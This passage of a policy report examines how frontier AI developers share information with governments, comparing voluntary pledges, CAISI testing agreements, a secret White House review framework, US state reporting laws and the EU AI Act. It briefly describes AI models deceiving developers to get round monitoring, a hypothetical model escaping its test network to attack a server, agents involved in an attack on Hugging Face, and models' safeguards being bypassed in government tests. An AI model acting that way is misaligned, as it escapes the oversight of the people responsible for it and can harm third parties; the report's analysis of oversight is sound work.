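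That is a strong promise on paper, though the company sets the level. The promises about information are weaker. A company may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. It should then share the fuller version with trusted parties, including its home government, "as appropriate". The company decides what is disproportionate and what is appropriate. It must also explain how, if at all, governments take part in assessing its models, so a company that involves no government can comply by saying so. Because the text refers to home governments, it places no specific obligation on an American developer to share information with UK AISI.

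### Testing agreements with the American institute

OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, in August 2024. Under these agreements, the institute expected to receive each company's major new models before and after release. The agreements also covered joint research on how to test models and reduce their risks. The institute planned to give the companies feedback together with its British counterpart.

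The government announced these agreements without publishing them. Outsiders therefore don't know what makes a new model "major", how many days of access the institute gets, or how either side can leave. Memoranda of understanding usually aren't enforceable in court, but whether these are depends on wording only the parties have seen.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The announcement does not list the changes or name OpenAI or Anthropic, although the earlier partnerships presumably include theirs. The stated purposes are now information-sharing, voluntary product improvements, and government understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. The announcement does not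 mention Britain, which had a role in the 2024 announcement. By September the White House was asking companies to withhold models from UK AISI.

Access before release lets CAISI find a weakness while the company can still fix it easily. Access after release matters because companies keep updating their models and filters, and outsiders find ways of using a model that nobody tried in the laboratory. The announcement provides for both but does not specify a period for either, or whether the company must hand over the version it will sell.

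According to the public terms, developers "frequently" provide models with reduced safeguards, which describes a practice without requiring it. If a company declined to remove a filter that CAISI wanted removed, the terms would not show who was in the right.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where officials can use sensitive knowledge such as how a foreign intelligence service breaks into networks. However, the developer's own engineers may not have the clearance to see exactly what the model did wrong.

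CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies. Evaluators from across government may take part in these tests and give feedback through the taskforce. A company that signs an agreement with CAISI, a small standards office, could therefore end up showing an unreleased model to officials from security agencies. The announcement sets no limit on what those agencies may do with what they learn.

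Several other terms remain unpublished, including whether a company must share its own test results, whether it must disclose models that only its staff use, who may publish CAISI's findings, and what happens if a test goes badly. The terms NIST summarizes give CAISI no power to delay a launch.

Within a week, the Commerce Department removed its announcement summarizing the agreements, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link led to an error message and later to CAISI's website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal.

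### Executive Order 14409

Four weeks after CAISI's announcement, President Trump signed an order that gave other parts of the government the leading role in reviewing models' cyber capabilities. The text published by the White House gave the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) 60 days to design the review. It gave the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, only a consulting role, even though NIST had just described CAISI as industry's primary point of contact for testing.

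The government shares assessments from its classified benchmark with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know in advance where the threshold for a covered frontier model is. On this point, officials know more than developers. The benchmark covers only cyber capability, so a model that was ordinary at hacking but unusually good at designing pathogens would not qualify.

The review process starts with the developer, which can ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition. Section 3 contains no procedure for starting a review of a model that the developer has not mentioned. The clause counts the government's access period back from the model's release to other trusted partners, not from its public release, as people often describe it. Suppose a company wants selected banks and power companies to have a model on 1 March and the public to have it on 1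 April. The government's access could begin on 30 January, two months before the public launch, or on 28 February, because "up to 30 days" sets a maximum and no minimum.

The company and the government choose the trusted partners together. The aim is for operators of hospitals, banks and utilities to use a powerful model to find holes in their own software before attackers have the same tool. Being chosen also has commercial value. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) worried that the provision would let officials pick winners and losers and leave excluded firms less prepared for attacks. They were writing about an earlier draft, but the signed order kept the provision. In its fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House denies that the administration is picking winners and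 losers.

Section 3 of the order rules out licensing, and on the day of the signing the White House announced on social media that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (Fortune, 2026). This seems to be a sincere account of what the order does, but it is a less complete account of the government's powers, for two reasons that appear in the order's text.

The refusal of licensing covers only what "this section" authorises, and Section 5 leaves intact every power agencies already hold by law. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used one of those powers, export-control law, to impose the June restriction on Anthropic. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the bureau's directive led within ninety minutes to a worldwide suspension of public access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau lifted the controls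 on 30 June. The complaint is an advocate's account, filed by a nonprofit suing the government. It also alleges that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement in late June to limit its newest models to partners vetted by the government.

Section 5 also states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so a developer under pressure to delay a launch could not sue on the basis of the no-licensing clause alone.

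### The abandoned draft and its 90 days

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he didn't like parts of the order and feared it would get in the way of America's lead over China.

Reports differed on the terms of the order he had declined to sign. Quartz (2026) reported that it would have required companies to give the government previews of their models. SiliconANGLE (2026) said it called on developers to submit certain models at least 90 days before release. Sources told CyberScoop that testing under the order would have been voluntary.

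The leaked text in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* supports CyberScoop's account. It sets a period of "up to 90 days" before the release to trusted partners, and its clause ruling out a licensing requirement is word for word the one Trump signed in June. Section 3 of the signed order is nearly the same as the leaked version, except that it changes the number of days and adds the Commerce Secretary to the list of people to consult. More than one draft existed, so a stricter version may have circulated among companies earlier that week, but the published one was voluntary.

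The cut from 90 days to 30 still made a practical difference. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a remark by Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, that companies had recently released six models in three months. If each had gone through a full 90-day review, officials would have been reviewing about six models at any time. With 30-day reviews, they would have been reviewing about two. The shorter period delays developers less as they compete with rivals, and it is easier for a government with few testers to manage.

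The main objection to the draft was that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, reportedly raised this with the president. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted the risk but thought the alternative was worse. Without an agreed process, they argued, the government would still get access, but through informal channels and on terms that changed from case to case. Events in June gave some support to both sides. Within three weeks of Frazier and Rozenshtein's article, the government had taken drastic action against one company's models, outside the process that the new order had set up.

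### A framework that only the companies have read

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete but would not reveal its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and Data Privacy and Security Insider reported that they submitted their edits jointly. Consulting companies is sensible when the scheme depends on them joining voluntarily, but a joint submission also lets competitors agree on how much they want to disclose. No smaller company or outside expert is known to have seen the draft at that stage.

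On 4 August more than ten companies reviewed the framework with ONCD at the White House. They included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, as well as the three that had commented on the draft, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that those attending agreed to the arrangement. The government has not issued a list of participants. The text may not have been final, since Yicai reported that people at the meeting were still discussing whether to hold another meeting.

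Outsiders know about the framework's contents from people who attended or were briefed. It reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they are state of the art and present a national security risk. One of Nolan's sources said the officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the framework, companies should submit a version as close to launch as possible. No single agency runs the review, so several officials share it.

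Asking for a nearly finished model lets the government test something close to what customers will use, but officials may first see the model after the company's own staff have used it for months. The executive order had allowed developers to offer models still under development.

Another reported term might partly fill this gap. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own. If so, the framework restricts internal use for up to 30 days, which most earlier promises did not cover. It would still not restrict internal use before the review starts.

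Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. This spares their developers a review, but some developers fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open-weight models that worry many officials in Washington.

#### The freedom-of-information dispute

On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued them. Two weeks later the two sides agreed on a narrower request, which covered the text of the framework, the identities of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, the software-vulnerability clearinghouse that the June order had called for. In a letter of 30 October the government refused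 to release any of it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal a few days later.

The government did have to describe what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an account from a small news site, summarises the list:

| Records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Main grounds for refusal |
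|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models | 7 | 31 July | National security, a cybersecurity statute, internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners have clearance | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, a cybersecurity statute, confidential business information |

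In the list, the messages about partners begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were approving who could use a model before they had finished writing the rules. This fits the allegation about OpenAI's private agreement. The government says it is withholding the messages because it drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD. So at least one developer has been giving the White House commercial information of a kind that none of the public pledges mentions.

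The government offered one record on legal authority, a draft of the order that apparently includes comments on the powers involved. Nothing on the list is described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

The national security exemption claimed for the framework protects only properly classified information. But a White House official who spoke to Axios in August seemed to treat the framework as unclassified, and argued that this was no reason to "broadcast" it to everyone. Officials may have classified the document later, or parts of it may reveal the secret threshold. A judge could examine whether the exemption applies, but Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions.

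More than two dozen organisations of the left and right signed a letter asking for the framework to be published, Semafor reported. The signatories listed in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute. Adam Thierer of R Street expected a licensing regime more arbitrary than anything Biden had proposed, while Americans for Responsible Innovation feared that the public could not hold companies to rules it had never seen. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out Protect Democracy's argument that an administration with a record of playing companies off against one another should have to show how it makes decisions.

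A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* was less troubled by the secrecy. He thought the government had no reliable way to certify a model as safe, so it did not yet have much to hide. He saw the scheme's real use as giving officials a head start on new cyber capabilities, and thought a government would want to keep that private anyway. His argument justifies keeping a benchmark secret better than it justifies secrecy about who takes part and under what law.

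### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 the companies made two further kinds of promise, neither of which commits them to giving information to a government. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the Indian news agency ANI.

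Such evaluators could learn things that CAISI does not, such as how engineers are currently using an unreleased model. How much of this reaches the public or officials depends on the contract. The Associated Press pointed out that the companies can also limit the evaluators' access or stop using them. Evaluators who want another contract have some of the same reasons to be tactful as an institute that wants access to another model.

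On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. All of them report to an independent committee of the company's board.

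The reports go only to the committee, which oversees the work and ensures that the company fixes any problems, according to the clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The committee has no stated duty to tell an official about those problems. The companies will also meet to agree on standards, and the signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law one day. The 2023 commitments, though loosely worded, asked companies to share more information with governments than the accord does.

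A truly independent board committee could still be valuable. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, which no safety institute can do, and they may learn things that a company would never disclose to a government. But they have duties to the company, and the worst findings are likely to be those that would hurt it most if they became public.

Trump called the accord morally binding. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took it as a sign that the United States would stick with self-regulation. By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up on 4 October to recommend how to oversee AI. Clayton has suggested that more may follow the accord. In an interview on 17 October, covered in MeriTalk's *AI Czar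 Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he spoke of making sure the commitments led to action. The force is considering mandatory incident reports, and its recommendations are due on about 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation.

### The terms side by side

In the table, "none known" means that nobody has announced a sanction but the full terms are not public.

| Promise | Signatories | Information promised | Recipient | Timing | Sanction | Public or secret |
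|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, later 15 | Reports on new models; information about risks | The public; other companies and governments | Reports at release; no date for the rest | None | Public |
| Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | None, as the British chair issued it | Models for testing | Governments | Before and after release | None | Public |
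| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Safety frameworks; fuller details "as appropriate" | The public; home governments and other trusted parties | Frameworks by February 2025 | None | Public |
| Agreements with the US institute, August 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Major new models | CAISI, under its earlier name | Before and after release | None known | Announced, but text unpublished |
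| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Models, frequently with reduced safeguards | CAISI and evaluators from other agencies | Before and after release | None known | Announced, but text unpublished |
| Framework under Executive Order 14409, August 2026 | Companies at the 4 August meeting; no official list | Covered frontier models | Federal government, then trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release to partners | None known | Order public, framework secret |
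| Embedded-evaluator pledges, September 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Access inside the company | Outside evaluators | Continuing access; no period known | None known | Pledges public |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Reports on controls and audits | A committee of each company's board | No deadline | None | Public |

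## Legal duties to report and official powers to ask

A company that breaks one of these promises faces no known fine. A statute can impose fines and let officials demand information that no one has volunteered. The US federal government created the first binding duty to report, which lasted about a year.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to require developers of the most powerful models to share information with the Commerce Department, including safety test results. The administration began to apply the requirement in late January 2024 (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The companies had committed to certain categories of test but did not yet have to follow a common standard, so two developers could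 both comply and submit results that could not be compared. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which removed the legal basis for the requirement.

Congress has not passed a replacement. The binding rules that developers now face come from three American states and the European Union.

### Who must file, and what

The California Legislature acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence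 Safety Measures Act* (2026).

In Europe the AI Act sets the duties in general terms, and the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must still obey the Act and show its compliance some other way.

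| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | General-purpose models; safety duties presumed to apply above 10^25 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the fuller duties | $500 million a year | Same | Same | None |
| Main filings with officials | Incident reports; summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts every two years | Same as New York, but with a yearly statement and a redacted audit report | Notice that a model has reached the threshold; safety framework; model report; incident reports |
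| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Confidentiality | Filings exempt from public-records law | Same | Same | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents | No protection in the Act | Same as California | General EU whistleblower law, and a commitment in the Code |
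| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The state laws share a core template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer above the computing threshold must report serious incidents and publish a short notice with each new model, with details such as its release date and intended uses. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, the developer must also publish a frontier safety framework and summarise its risk assessments.

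All three penalty clauses apply only to these large developers. A company that has trained a frontier model but earned less than $500 million must by law report an incident, yet it faces no fine under those clauses if it doesn't. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But a start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a leading model before it has sold much, and the revenue test would then exempt it from those fines. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

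Much of what the states require companies to disclose goes on their websites, where officials read the same document as the public. A company may redact the document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 does not expressly give California's Office of Emergency Services the right to see that version.

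A signatory of the Code must give the EU AI Office a model report before it puts the model on the market, covering how it identified, analysed and reduced the most serious risks, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The public may get only a summary, which signatories publish when it is needed to reduce risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The AI Act also requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, the computing threshold. This notice can arrive while the model is still in training, which partly solves the problem that officials cannot ask about a model they don't know exists.

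The state laws make one kind of voluntary promise enforceable, because a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own published framework. Since the company writes the framework, its lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague. New York's law may leave them slightly less room to do so, because it requires a description "in detail" of how the company "handles" each subject, while California's requires only a description of how the company "approaches" each one.

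Each state also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Such a ban is enough by itself only under Grossman's demanding assumptions, and the legislators evidently did not want to rely on them.

Illinois also requires an annual audit by an outside firm. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted material, but the developer may require it to work on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the law on frameworks, public reports and internal-use summaries, so a clean audit would not mean that a model is safe. It does not have to check incident reporting, which a different part of the law covers. The developer publishes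 a redacted copy of the findings within 30 days and sends the same version to the state.

### What counts as an incident

The state laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly, so a developer could have a serious problem that doesn't qualify. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term refers to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

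Suppose a model escapes its practice network and breaks into a stranger's server, causing perhaps a few million dollars in damage but no injuries. Under California law, the developer would probably have to report this only if the model had used deception to escape, and its lawyers could still dispute whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. Under the European Code, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody was injured. The EU's AI Office could therefore learn of a theft of model weights from a Californian company even if the office in California does not.

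The Code's other deadlines depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

California's 15 days and New York's 72 hours also start at different points. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and a company could argue that it had discovered nothing until its investigation finished. In New York and Illinois, the period starts once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes a slow investigation a weaker excuse for reporting late. Where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require notice within 24 hours to whichever authority is appropriate. That might be the police, so the office responsible for AI incidents may hear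 about the most serious cases second-hand.

A first report can be very short. The states ask for the date, the reason the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. California and New York also ask whether the company was using the model internally. Sending more information later is optional, although New York's new office can make rules that require it. Signatories of the European Code have to describe the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. They then send an update every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

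#### Who may see the reports, and who may speak

Members of the public cannot obtain incident reports through state records laws, but officials can pass them on. California's attorney general and emergency office may send them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after they "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets and security. The public will get an annual summary without names, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

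SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body. It is unclear whether this exception covers the unpublished testing agreements with CAISI. California may also accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule in place of those required by SB 53. If the Super Intelligence Force's work leads to mandatory federal reports, a developer could ask to file only with the federal government. New York requires developers that file a federal report to send the state a copy at the same time.

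The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois protect a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but a product engineer who sees evidence of such a risk may not, and would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. In California, once a covered employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

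Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, send a monthly update to the person who raised a concern, and share the reports with directors every quarter. The bill's list of people to whom a covered employee may safely speak includes the attorney general and federal authorities, but not the California emergency office. New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes.

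### Models that only the company uses

The state laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a company need not publish a report on a model that only its own staff use. Officials would have to learn about such a model from the quarterly summaries that SB 53 created.

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. New York allows a different schedule only if the state office agrees. California's clause does not order the company to make an assessment. That obligation arises indirectly, because the company must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. A developer whose framework commits it to few assessments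 could have little to summarise.

The statute also does not specify which tests the summary should cover or whether it must name the models. The summary is about catastrophic risk, so an official could read four summaries a year without learning that the company's best model now writes most of the company's training code.

European rules are more specific about use but less clear about timing. Under the Code, a model report describes how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop or evaluate other models, but the report is due when the model goes on the market. The Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*, defines a provider partly by what it places on the market or puts into service. It is therefore debatable how far the Act covers a model that a San Francisco company uses only internally.

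#### What a useful report would contain

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes what such reports should contain. It covers any model that a company uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining the systems used to build them. This includes models that customers can also use, because a product already on sale can do risky work inside the company too.

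Their list covers what the models can do, what the company uses them for, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. Some items are numerical. A developer would report the share of its internal computing that goes to these models, and how long they typically work without human steering, whether seconds, hours or days. It would also give their scores on public tests of AI research skill. Because the full list is long, the paper picks out four questions that seem to offer the most for the least trouble:

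- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees some?
- How far do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of changes to the training process for frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

An official would probably learn most from the last of these about how close a company is to letting AI build AI. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changes significantly. They prefer a separate periodic report to a chapter in the system card, because a system card appears only when a company launches a product. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted outside evaluators would get the details.

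#### The objections

The paper sets out several objections developers may raise. Rivals could learn from a report on computing power that a new training run has begun. A description of how models fit into research could reveal methods that took years to develop. If a company announced that it had moved much of its computing to internal research, competitors might feel forced to do the same. An account of how a company monitors its models could help a thief or a misaligned model avoid the monitoring. The tests are also expensive to run properly.

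The concern about secrets has come up in practice. Illinois legislators amended SB 315 to address concerns from Anthropic and others. The changes clarified auditors' qualifications, what the audit covers and how proprietary information is protected, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station Rewind 93.5.

Most of these objections are to publication. They are much weaker against a confidential report to an official who can keep it safe, and all three states require precautions to limit who sees the internal-use summaries. Charnock and colleagues also suggest disclosing sensitive facts later or giving computing figures as proportions. Companies already disclose some of this information when it suits them. Anthropic has said that staff widely used its Mythos model late in its development, and that it set aside 24 hours to stress-test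 the model's alignment before wide internal use.

Confidentiality does not remove a company's fear that the regulator will dislike what it reads. Charnock and colleagues concede this and answer that companies benefit from finding weaknesses early. That is true of weaknesses the company did not know about, but the argument is less persuasive for those it knew about and had decided to accept. A duty to report findings could also give companies more reason to avoid testing.

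Verifying a report is harder, because the official who receives it usually has no access to the internal model. The developer could therefore understate a risk without much fear of contradiction. Even an honest report can include only what the company knows. David Rein, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities that Anthropic could not have reported beforehand. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. Such access is therefore commercially possible, though no state law requires companies to give it to officials.

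Charnock and colleagues nonetheless think companies have only weak incentives to mislead regulators, because a company's reports create a written record that could later count against it. How well this deters companies depends on how likely they are to be caught and what happens to them if they are.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a company cares only about money. It will report an unwelcome fact if the cost of reporting is below the expected penalty for hiding it, which is the chance of detection, d, multiplied by the fine, P:

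C < d × P

Suppose that reporting costs a company $20 million, mostly through a delayed launch, extra safeguards and lost customers. Suppose also that the company has a turnover of $20 billion, so the maximum European penalty, 3% of turnover, is $600 million. The table shows the expected penalty at several probabilities of detection.

| Chance of detection | California, or a first violation in New York or Illinois ($1 million) | Later violation in New York or Illinois ($3 million) | EU ($600 million) |
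|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $30,000 | $6 million |
| 3.3% | $33,000 | $100,000 | $20 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $300,000 | $60 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $300 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $3 million | $600 million |

Under the European rule, the company reports if it thinks the chance of detection is greater than one in 30. A single state fine is too small to make reporting worthwhile, even if detection is certain. To fine the company $20 million, California would have to prove 20 separate violations and New York would have to prove eight. New York's original bill would have given the company more reason to report, with fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the 2026 amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million.

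This treats the $20 million as money that a company saves by staying quiet. If the truth comes out anyway, the customers may leave and the launch may slip just the same, and then there is a fine on top. Hiding the fact now has an expected cost of d × (C + P), so the company reports if:

d > C / (C + P)

This gives 20/21, or about 95%, for California, 20/23, or about 87%, for a later violation in New York, and 20/620, or about 3%, for the EU. On this view state fines have some effect, but only a small one, because a company that was sure of being caught would report even without a fine.

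The calculation makes the European rule look stronger than it is in some ways, because 3% is the maximum and a fine must be proportionate to the infringement. The rule also gives less protection against smaller companies. Even if detection were certain and the simple version of the rule applied, 3% of turnover would exceed $20 million only for companies with a turnover above about $670 million. The €15 million floor is also below $20 million at recent exchange rates.

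The state fines should work tolerably well for late forms and missing web pages. If routine paperwork costs $50,000, a $1 million fine is enough to make compliance worthwhile once the chance of detection passes 5%. Executives also dislike being sued by an attorney general, whatever the sum, and a proven violation could help people who sue over the harm itself. The fines are weakest when a company has learned something very damaging to admit, which is also when officials most need to know about it.

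If legislators will not raise the penalty for failing to report, they can try to raise the chance of detection through whistleblower protection or audits. New York has neither, so its shorter reporting deadline may be less effective in practice than it seems.

### The power to ask questions

All of these filings depend on the company deciding that a duty applies, so an official who suspects that something is missing needs a way to ask for it. SB 53 does not expressly authorize the Office of Emergency Services to demand further information from a developer. New York and Illinois require large developers to name three contacts who will receive official inquiries.

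The EU AI Office has much more power to request information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers that the drafters designed to escalate. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to hand over the documents the Act obliges it to keep and any other information needed to judge its compliance. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. This dialogue resembles the persuasion at the wide base of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. The Commission's scientific panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to send a request. The Commission can fine a provider that does not respond or gives an incomplete or misleading answer.

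Article 92 goes further by letting the AI Office examine the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office can appoint independent experts and request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. UK AISI and CAISI get this kind of access by agreement, but the AI Office can compel it. The third power lets the Commission require changes and, as a last resort, have a model withdrawn from the European market.

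The Commission gained the power to send binding requests for information on 2 August 2026 and sent its first ones late that month. Once an official asks for a particular test report, the company must produce it, admit that it does not exist, or risk a fine for a misleading reply. This makes it harder for a developer to conceal evidence by appearing to have none. But officials have to know which report to ask for, and a request that is too broad may bring in thousands of pages that nobody at the AI Office has time to read.

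The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can also compel companies to produce documents. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The FTC usually examines whether a company has treated people unfairly or deceived them, so it can compare what a developer told customers about safety with its engineers' internal messages. It is less well placed to judge whether an unreleased model is dangerous.

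Congress can ask companies about any subject. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the same attack, according to Axios. A company doesn't have to answer a senator's letter, but a committee can follow it with a subpoena. Knowingly giving Congress false answers is a crime, so lawyers review even voluntary answers carefully. Hearings also have the advantage of being open to the public.

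By early December 2026, no fine under the California or European rules appears to have been made public, and the New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. The companies' replies to the Commission, the FTC and Hawley do not appear to be public either. California's first annual summary of incidents, due from January 2027, will be hard to interpret if it shows few incidents. There may have been few, the definition may have excluded most of what went wrong, or some developers may have calculated that they were better off not reporting.

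## What government tests of unreleased models have found

The public can see much more of what officials have learned from voluntary testing than from the new reporting laws. UK AISI has published results since 2024, including some on models that customers could not yet use.

When testers find a hole in a filter, engineers may be able to close it within days. A model that can take over a company's network is harder to deal with, because the developer can only build stronger safeguards around the model, restrict who gets it or hold it back.

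### Early tests and repairs

UK AISI reported in February 2024 that it had started testing advanced models before release. Its early published results identified the models only by colours such as Red and Purple, according to the online reference site Longterm Wiki. All of the models were highly vulnerable to basic attempts to get round their refusals, and some produced harmful answers without any such attempt. Withholding the names probably made companies more willing to take part, but it meant customers couldn't tell whose product had failed.

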